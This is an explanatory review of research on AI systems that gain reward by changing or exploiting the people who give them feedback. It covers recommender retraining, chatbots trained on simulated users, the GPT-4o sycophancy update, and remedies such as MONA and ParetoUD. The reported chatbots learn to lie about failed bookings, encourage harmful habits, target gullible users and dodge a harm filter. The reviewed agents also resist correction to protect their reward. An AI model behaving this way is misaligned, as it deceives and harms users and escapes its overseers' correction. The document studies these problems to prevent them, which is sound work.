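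After excluding participants who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we ignore ties, a random person who had seen the crashes would favour caution more than a random person who had seen the safe car about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

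A labeller's wrong belief about how a system behaves can make the trained system worse. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents whose actions were sometimes random. At the highest level of randomness, the agent scored −7.36 on average when the simulated labels accounted for the randomness, and −8.45 when they were based on the assumption that the agent had perfect control. Labels based on that assumption taught the agent to walk too close to the cliffs.

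In the human study, the researchers' videos changed the labellers' beliefs. An agent that later trains on those labels can't change the labels, but it inherits any mistakes the beliefs caused. To keep beliefs accurate, Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing labellers the current agent's behaviour between rounds of data collection. The agent's behaviour could then affect the labels used to train it next.

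## Repeated retraining and feedback from live users

A policy can't change a fixed dataset while training on it. But once developers release the policy, it affects what users do, and their behaviour becomes the data for the next round. A series of static training rounds can therefore lead to the same policy that a system planning far ahead would follow.

### How retraining lengthens the horizon

Many recommenders predict a long-term metric for each item and show the item with the highest prediction. In 2016, for example, YouTube used the time a user would spend watching during a whole session, according to Carroll and colleagues. Such a system looks short-sighted because it makes one choice at a time and never plans a sequence. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe what happens if the platform keeps retraining it:

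1. A model Q̂(s, a) predicts the long-term metric for each situation s and each item a.
2. The recommender always shows the item with the highest Q̂.
3. The platform records what users do and how the metric turns out.
4. It continues training Q̂ on these records and goes back to step 2.

This loop is a form of policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. After retraining, Q̂ estimates the value of choosing each item if the current policy makes all the later choices. Choosing the item with the highest Q̂ then gives a policy at least as good as the current one. To see why, suppose the new policy makes only the first choice in a session and the old policy makes the rest. The session is worth at least as much as before, because the new policy chose the item with the highest value given the old policy's later choices. The same is true if the new policy also makes the second choice,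 then the third, until it makes them all.

If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop converges to the policy with the best long-term metric. Carroll and colleagues found that some people who build recommenders already knew this, but knew of no published proof, so they provided one.

Bob's example shows how influence can emerge from the loop. Suppose each session has ten steps and the metric is the total real-time reward. At first, the system nearly always does nothing, but it occasionally shows someone a conspiracy video at random. Some users are already conspiracy theorists. The retrained model would make these predictions for the first choice in a session:

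| First choice | After one round of records | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original views: do nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Original views: show a video | −120 | 800 |
| Conspiracy theorist: do nothing | −10 | −10 |
| Conspiracy theorist: show a video | 80 | 1,000 |

In the first round, a video shown to Bob is worth −100. The system then does nothing, which is worth another −100 to him as a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original views for eight steps worth 10 each. The total is −120, so the next policy doesn't show him the video. But it starts showing videos to people who are already conspiracy theorists, because they like the videos.

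This makes converting Bob worthwhile. If he now gets a video at random, the system keeps showing him more, and the session is worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. After the second retraining, the system therefore begins by converting him. In both retrainings, the model only learned to predict a metric from records it could not change. If the metric had covered only the next step, the system would have kept leaving Bob alone however often the platform retrained it.

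Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender is the longest horizon among the metrics it optimises. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's horizon is one reply if it is retrained on ratings of single replies, but extends to a week if it is retrained on whether users come back the next week.

The equivalence holds only under idealised conditions. Carroll and colleagues caution that long-term metrics are hard to predict and that users and content change between rounds. Real recommenders also filter and reorder the items they select, for instance to add variety. Nobody had yet studied how much these complications reduce a recommender's ability to influence people.

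Regular retraining does not necessarily prevent lock-in either. Suppose developers keep recording Bob's latest preferences and train the system to satisfy them. If the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will want more conspiracy videos each time they record his preferences.

### Selecting the models that changed their users

Developers also compare versions of a model and keep the best one, which can reward long-term effects that each version's own training ignores. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by its own behaviour, such as when a recommender changes its users' interests.

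Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner that would learn the behaviour given unlimited capacity and training, and hidden from one that would not. They designed two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

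| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating always loses 0.5 now and gains 1 on the next move. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should therefore defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per move and constant cooperation earns 0. Cooperation here represents influence, since the agent gives up some reward now for an easier situation later.

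Agents trained to maximise only the current reward almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop of population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

The outer loop evaluated each agent by its reward on the last move of the interval. An agent that had been cooperating tended to do well on that move because it benefited from its previous cooperation. The outer loop therefore copied cooperative agents, although each agent's training pushed it towards defection. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Shorter intervals also made this more likely, because the outer loop could intervene more often.

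In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the first number from 1 to about 1.25, but reduces the later error on the other. Learners did not use this strategy under ordinary training, but often did under population-based training.

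Agents sometimes cooperated even when the outer loop intervened after every move, so a longer time scale does not fully explain these results. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation is correlated with higher rewards. Krueger and colleagues found that this correlation could be enough by itself to sustain cooperation. When they trained agents by Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, the agents in three of five runs kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Setting the horizon to one step therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will behave as if only immediate reward mattered.

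Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives something up to improve its environment, the next learner there gets the benefit. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to close to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten agents with an outer loop that intervened after every move, where cooperation still reached 20%.

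An ordinary A/B test, in which separate groups of users try different versions of a product, could act as a similar outer loop. In the digest example, suppose one version of the assistant gives each reader what she wants, which is worth 7 a day on average. A second version happens to convert readers of analyses on the first day, and afterwards everyone values its digests at 10. If each version keeps the same readers for a month and the developers choose the one with the better final week, they will choose the second. Moving readers between versions every day would remove this advantage, since the first version would also score 10 with the converted readers.

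But context swapping worked poorly in a more complicated test. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in topics it showed them and used the service less if they disliked its choices. The outer loop selected among 20 recommenders by how accurately they predicted clicks. This made predictions improve faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. So a recommender can make its audience more predictable by driving some users away, even without changing anyone's preferences.

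The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. At lower accuracy, the outer loop reduced the shift. The researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, so the results aren't evidence of how real readers behave. They do show that changing the training procedure can lead a system to exploit those reactions even when the performance measure stays the same.

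### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested repeated retraining on language models. They used about 130,000 opening scenarios written by another language model, in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
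| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | To play down the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political stance | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Language models also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the top sixteenth as if users had given it a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. They updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from replies labelled good or bad instead of from pairwise comparisons. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

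The original chatbot was almost entirely harmless, apart from some of its advice. It learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, which became more extreme with further training. A different training method gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

In the therapy and politics conversations, the chatbot could do well just by telling users what they already wanted to hear, without changing their preferences. In the booking conversations, it exploited the fact that users couldn't see the error message.

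The advice conversations come closest to an incentive to change the user. The researchers wrote the simulation so that if the chatbot persuaded the user to do something harmful, she had a good experience, and she then tended to rate the following replies more highly. The reward was the average rating over the conversation, so changing what she did tended to raise the chatbot's reward.

Williams and colleagues call these behaviours feedback gaming. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people, such as changes to their values, though they accept that feedback gaming could also fit a mathematical definition of tampering. They gave trained models a private space to reason before replying. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it was distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. This makes it difficult to infer a model's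 intentions from its written reasoning.

### Targeting a few users

Most people would probably not reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so in a further experiment Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated therapy users respond well to harmful replies. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, including character traits. It learned to identify the vulnerable 2% and behave harmfully only towards them.

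In one comparison, a man wrote that he had been losing his temper with his kitchen staff and his wife. When his profile described him as independent, the chatbot praised his honesty and offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the same chatbot blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

Giving such replies to everyone would have lowered the average rating, because 98% of users would have disliked them. By using the profiles, the chatbot could get higher ratings from the other 2% without lowering the rest. A small share of exploitable users is therefore enough to create an incentive for such replies, if the model can recognise those users. In follow-up tests where half of the users were exploitable, the model could recognise them from arbitrary traits, subtle differences in the first message, or the user's second message,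 though sometimes a little less reliably.

Paid labellers are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the particular person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what works on labellers on average. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about each of them.

The targeting also makes the problem easier to miss. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original. These tests didn't include the profiles that triggered its harmful behaviour.

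### What filtering and safety data did

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. First, they mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so developers who relied on those tests might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

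The second was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. The researchers tried several versions, including ones that used a general instruction, a list of principles or a harm score from 1 to 5. Another version used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

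In the booking conversations, filtering could stop the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. For example, after an error with tickets for a film festival, it suggested that the user try a shorter film first because subtitles can be tiring. The reply gets around the filter because it sounds like reasonable advice to anyone who doesn't know about the error.

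In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies. The chatbot still learned to produce them, even though it trained only on borderline cases that the filter had labeled harmless.

These experiments are strong evidence of an incentive in the simulation, since the harmful behaviours earned higher ratings and training made them more common. They don't show how often training on real users' feedback would produce these behaviours, because the booking tool always failed and harmful actions in the advice conversations always led to a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions are unrealistic, but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful replies.

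The simulated feedback was also much more plentiful than real feedback. The researchers could rank every conversation by its rating, whereas few real users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so a model trained on real feedback might take much longer to learn from a rare type of user. On the other hand, the simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten became unstable and did not produce much more harm. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation over longer conversations more effective.

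### The GPT-4o update

Some companies already retrain chatbots on live feedback. Williams and colleagues cite the companion apps Replika and Chai as examples, and Meta has trained a reward model on users' heart reactions. The best-documented failure is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. By the company's account, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

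The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including the extra reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

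OpenAI described this as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The episode therefore shows an effect of the whole update, and it is uncertain how much of that effect came from user feedback.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results were favourable, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions.

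A preference for agreeable replies could help a sycophantic model twice, first by raising its reward during training and then by favoring it in the comparison with the previous model. This is evidence of an incentive to please people, but not to change their preferences, because existing users may have liked agreeable replies from the start.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But the argument by Carroll and colleagues implies that repeatedly retraining on a long-term metric also lengthens the model's effective horizon. Training could then favour models that change what satisfies people.

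### What real users reward

Experiments with real people support the claim that flattery earns approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. These differences appeared in both hypothetical and live conversations.

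Whether training encourages flattery also depends on what the developer measures. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective chatbot with an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones. Participants gave the objective chatbot an average respect rating of 3.66 and the most sycophantic one 4.47. But they exchanged about as many messages with the objective chatbot (3.57 on average) as with the most sycophantic one (3.28). Training on these ratings would have favoured the sycophantic chatbot, while training on conversation length would not.

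The same experiment gives mixed evidence on whether sycophancy changes people's views. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The average change in confidence didn't differ significantly between chatbots, so sycophancy may not have caused the rise. However, the odds that a participant became less confident were about five times higher with the objective chatbot than with the ordinary one, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6).

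Prolonged use of a sycophantic chatbot appears to change whom people turn to for help. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When participants could choose among reply styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

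These findings come closer to the concern about preference change than the ratings do. People chose the sycophantic chatbot, and using it changed how they approached their relationships. A company that trained on return visits might therefore benefit from the change. But the chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study did not learn to cause this change by training on return visits.

As with the feed experiments, researchers would still have to show that the change itself leads to more reward later. For example, two groups could use different chatbots for several weeks, one of them sycophantic, and then rate the same new replies. If the sycophantic chatbot's users rated agreeable replies higher than the other group did, a system trained over that period would gain by changing its users as well as by pleasing them.

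## Remedies and what each gives up

A system can gain from changing people when its actions can affect its reward through their preferences or feedback. Designers can block this path by holding the reward function fixed while the system plans, tying the reward to something the system can't change, leaving out gains that come through people's preferences, or not counting later rewards. Each remedy also removes something useful, and the system can still change people by accident.

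### Planning with the current reward function

An agent that can alter its future reward function may do so to collect more reward later. To remove this incentive, Everitt and colleagues consider a design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for agents able to rewrite their own code. At step k, the agent scores every future state S by its present reward function, Θ_k, even if the function will have changed by then:

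ordinary agent: R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

current-reward agent: R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. A current-reward agent gains nothing by switching the reward for diamonds to +1, because it evaluates that plan with its current reward function.

The agent may still contradict itself. It might push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction from the user, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. If it foresees this, it has an incentive to preserve its current reward function rather than change it, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

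Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that chooses each action as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions. It neither avoids the user nor seeks out the switches, so she corrects it and it gathers diamonds. This works if the reward depends only on the state of the world and nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. Otherwise the agent might, for example, change the function to convince others that it will cooperate.

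An agent that doesn't resist corrections also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents, and it doesn't prepare for corrections it could have predicted.

Carroll and colleagues work out how a similar agent would treat people if it always planned according to their current preferences. It would leave Bob alone while he held his original views, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him videos. It would encourage Derek to become a poet and stop once he disliked being one. His old ambition returns when the agent leaves him alone, so the agent would then start encouraging him again.

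### Learning the intended reward directly

An agent can instead treat the intended reward as an unknown fact and use people's feedback as evidence about it, as in an assistance game. Feedback then affects the reward only by informing the agent's later choices. Under assumptions similar to those above, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid, it visits the user as soon as possible if it knows her corrections are trustworthy, and it learns nothing from a source it knows to be unreliable.

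Such an agent can prepare for several possible reward functions at once, which may make it more careful about side effects. But its designers have to specify how feedback depends on the intended reward. The agent can't learn this from data because it never observes the intended reward. The usual assumption, that people act more or less rationally, doesn't describe feedback that the agent has tampered with. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Counterfactual learning doesn't require designers to specify this, though it too can ignore valid corrections.

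Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent learns about the intended reward directly but plans as if its learning process will not change. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to stop her.

Neither approach prevents an agent from falsifying the observations its reward function receives. In another version of the grid, the agent can cover its camera with fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues consider rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about where the diamonds are. It needs accurate beliefs to predict what it will observe, so it has a reason to track the real diamonds. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs and the agent's observations sometimes reveal where the real diamonds are.

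### Recommenders have no fixed target

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these designs don't transfer to recommenders. Direct learning, counterfactual learning and the agent that protects its reward function all assume that the hidden reward parameters don't affect what happens next. Recommenders break this assumption because users' hidden preferences affect the clicks the system records. Designers could satisfy the assumption by leaving clicks out of the record, but the recommender couldn't then learn which recommendations work.

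When the assumption fails, the designs lose their guarantee, though this alone doesn't prove that the system benefits from manipulation. The designs also require a fixed intended reward, which changeable preferences don't provide.

They think designers could adapt the agent that ignores future changes. A platform would first model a user's preferences, then reward the recommender for the engagement the model predicts instead of for her actual clicks. The recommender would gain nothing by changing her preferences, because the model wouldn't change with them. But if she became interested in politics on her own, the recommender would keep showing her few political posts, which is a form of lock-in. To avoid this, the platform would have to know how her preferences would develop without its influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this an open problem, despite earlier work on estimating natural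 preference shifts.

### Leaving out gains that come through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose that a system count only the reward it would get without changing the user. They distinguish "delicate state", the parts of the world that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate with harmful results. For example, a platform may know how to price the bandwidth its videos use, but not which political views its users should hold. Asset prices can also be delicate, because deliberately moving them may count as illegal market manipulation.

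The system evaluates an action a by calculating the total reward if it took a but the delicate state Z developed as it would have under a default action, ā.

In the earlier table of click rates, political posts got clicks 80% of the time because they made the user more partisan. If the default is apolitical posts, the calculation uses her original opinion, under which political posts score 40% and apolitical posts 50%. The recommender therefore shows apolitical posts and gives up 30 percentage points of clicks. If the default were political posts, the calculation would use her partisan opinion for both options. Political posts would then score 80% and apolitical posts 30%, so the recommender would show political posts. The remedy therefore protects her original opinion only if the designers choose the right default.

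Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective creates no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. The state may still change as a side effect, as it does for the user who clicks on 80% of political posts regardless of her opinion.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while facing many competing influences.

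There is some evidence against this. Carroll and colleagues point out that users in the simulated recommender tested by Farquhar and colleagues did not appear to be stable in this sense. In the field experiment on X, the algorithm shifted some political attitudes, although there was no evidence that it had learned to do so. Researchers can show that a state is unstable by finding ordinary behaviour that leads to bad results, but proving that one is stable remains an open problem.

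The calculation is also hard to carry out, because experiments can't measure the effects it needs beyond a single step. Nobody can show a user political posts for weeks while her opinion develops as if she had seen none. Designers have to rely on a causal model of their users instead.

The system also gives up beneficial influence. For example, a maths tutor that treats its student's interest as delicate gets no credit for the learning that results from making her more interested.

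### Changing the horizon

A system with a shorter horizon has less to gain from changing what people will want later. Carroll and colleagues show two ways this can reduce influence. If it takes ten steps to talk someone into a belief, a system trained over five steps can't finish. A system may also have time to influence someone but not to recover the initial loss, as with Bob over two steps.

But a short horizon can also hide the later harms of influence, such as users' loss of trust after seeing clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test was successful.

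Whether the system shows clickbait also depends on how it plans. If a session has a fixed length, the best policy in the clickbait example is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, because the session ends before the lost trust lowers the reward. A system that looks at least two steps ahead and replans at every step never reaches a last step, so it shows only news.

A horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may encourage other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops showing clickbait but learns to make its users addicted. They also construct an example in which influence is optimal exactly when the number of steps in the horizon is odd. Influence earns 1 at every step. Leaving the person alone earns a small amount, ε, at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Over three steps, influence earns more (3 against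 2 + ε), but over four it earns less (4 against 4 + ε).

Designers may not know a system's effective horizon. Repeated retraining on a long-term metric or selecting among versions of a model can lengthen it, and context swapping only sometimes prevents this. A truly short-sighted system is also less useful. For example, a tutor that considers only today's results has no reason to set a dull exercise that will help next month.

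### Approval in place of long-term reward

*MONA* (2025) describes a way to recover some of that foresight without letting a system discover its own long-term strategies. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the system maximises only

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The tutor can now set the dull exercise because a teacher expects it to help. Later results don't affect the reward for that choice, so training can't teach the tutor a strategy just because it happens to pay off ten steps later.

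The outcome depends largely on where the approval comes from. Over ten steps, Bob's first conspiracy video has an immediate reward of −100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. If a human overseer sees no future benefit in converting him, the system leaves him alone. If the platform replaces the overseer's judgement with predicted later engagement, the video gets 900 in approval and inaction gets 90. The totals are then 800 and 100, so the system converts him. The repeatedly retrained recommender learned to predict these same totals.

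*MONA* presents the method as reducing multi-step reward hacking, in which a system exploits its reward through a series of actions, in exchange for more single-step reward hacking, which is easier to address. But single steps can still do damage. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, single answers misled human evaluators, and a persuasive action could mislead an overseer in the same way.

The system also no longer has an incentive to learn strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, because they bring no extra approval. This protects people from opaque manipulation, but it prevents the system from learning good plans whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

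### Choosing whose preferences to serve

None of these remedies determines which of a person's changing preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including the real-time, initial and final rewards. The table shows what the other five would lead a system to do. In its examples, Derek starts out wanting to be a poet, and the news reader starts out trusting the recommender.

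| Objective | How it judges a plan | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had at each step without the system | Leave him alone | Keep encouraging him | Show clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | By current preferences, allowing only plans that don't alter how preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news |
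| Myopic | By current preferences, counting only the next step | Leave him alone if he has his original views | Encourage him | Show clickbait while she trusts it |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the designers choose | Leave him alone by his original views; show videos by the conspiracy theorist's | Encourage him by his ambition; leave him alone by his later dislike | Show clickbait by her trusting preferences; show news by her disillusioned ones |
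| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have, each compared with inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news |

The natural-shifts objective avoids some lock-in because it follows preference changes that would have happened anyway. But it doesn't aim to help people do better than they would have without the system, and it can still harm them. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant keeps encouraging him, and the objective never takes into account his dislike of the life that comes with it. The penalty that reduced induced shifts in simulated recommenders used this objective as one of three components.

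The constrained objective rules out influence by definition, but in most of the examples inaction is then the only option left.

How well a privileged objective works depends on what the designers choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (2004) would use the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can observe those preferences, and serving them could also change the preferences a person actually has, just as serving Derek's ambition makes him unhappy.

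### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence only when it is clearly welcome. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes this test if it does at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward under θ. The "Pareto" part then excludes any passing policy if another passing policy scores higher under at least one reward function and no lower under any other.

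Doing nothing always passes the first test, and it is often the only option that does. Over three steps, doing nothing is worth 30 by Bob's original preferences, while a plan with a single conspiracy video is worth −80. The test therefore rules out every plan that includes a video, however much the conspiracy theorist would value it. Diana's numbers are the same, so the test never allows the trainer to nudge her either. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can't do anything unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it.

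ParetoUD does allow influence in another of the paper's examples. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The undecided Taylor would be equally satisfied with either career. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is best, but all three selves agree that staying stuck is worst. Under ParetoUD, the assistant should therefore encourage one of the careers, but the objective doesn't determine which.

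Agreement among all of someone's possible selves doesn't make the method of influence acceptable. ParetoUD also permits the assistant to make Charlie anxious about dehydration so that he drinks two units of water instead of one. He considers two units better than one whether he is relaxed or anxious. His anxiety is part of the state of mind from which he judges, so it doesn't count against the plan in any comparison made within a single state of mind. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

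### Which changes are legitimate

Several of these remedies compare people's preferences with what they would have been without the system. This standard is attractive because designers don't have to rank people's values and the system can't choose its own standard. But the way someone's preferences would develop without the system isn't necessarily good for her. People often go to a tutor or a therapist because they want help changing how they would otherwise develop.

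It is also hard to establish what would have happened without the system, especially once people rely on it. A baseline recorded at the end of the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) would already have included the sycophantic chatbot's influence. Carroll and colleagues still find an inaction baseline helpful for analysis, and they argue that designers should be especially cautious where they can't define one.

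People's preferences about their own preferences offer another standard. Diana may want to become someone who enjoys exercise, while Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. Their reward functions are identical only because the functions omit these preferences.

Suppose Diana, while tired, values becoming energised at 400. By her tired preferences, three nudges are now worth −300 + 400 = 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Once energised, she prefers nudges anyway, so nudging passes the test of unambiguous desirability. If Bob values his conversion at −400, the conspiracy videos fail the test by an even wider margin.

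Relying on higher-level preferences helps only as long as the system can't change them too. Alice's worries led her to ask her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, but the assistant changed that preference by soothing those worries. Someone still has to decide whether her earlier or later wishes should take priority.

A neutral rule would decide such cases from their mathematical structure alone, without considering what the preferences are about. Carroll and colleagues argue that no such rule can be right in every case. Suppose a system should follow Bob's original preferences but the preferences Diana has when energised. Their situations have the same actions, effects and rewards, so a rule that uses only these must produce the same behaviour in both and will be wrong about one of them.

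One objection is that the description is incomplete, and that better questions would reveal the difference, as the values of 400 and −400 do. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice. A social media feed may affect someone's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties at once, and which influence is acceptable is a separate question for each.

Carroll and colleagues' argument allows that each case may have a right answer, but that answer can depend on facts the model leaves out. Designers can restrict a system to giving help that every possible version of the person would welcome and risk favouring inaction, or they can judge for themselves which influence is acceptable and risk getting it wrong. The researchers are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, because people generally manage to help one another without a theory of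 whose preferences count when someone changes. They compare this to combining different people's preferences, which societies still do despite proofs that no method satisfies every reasonable requirement.
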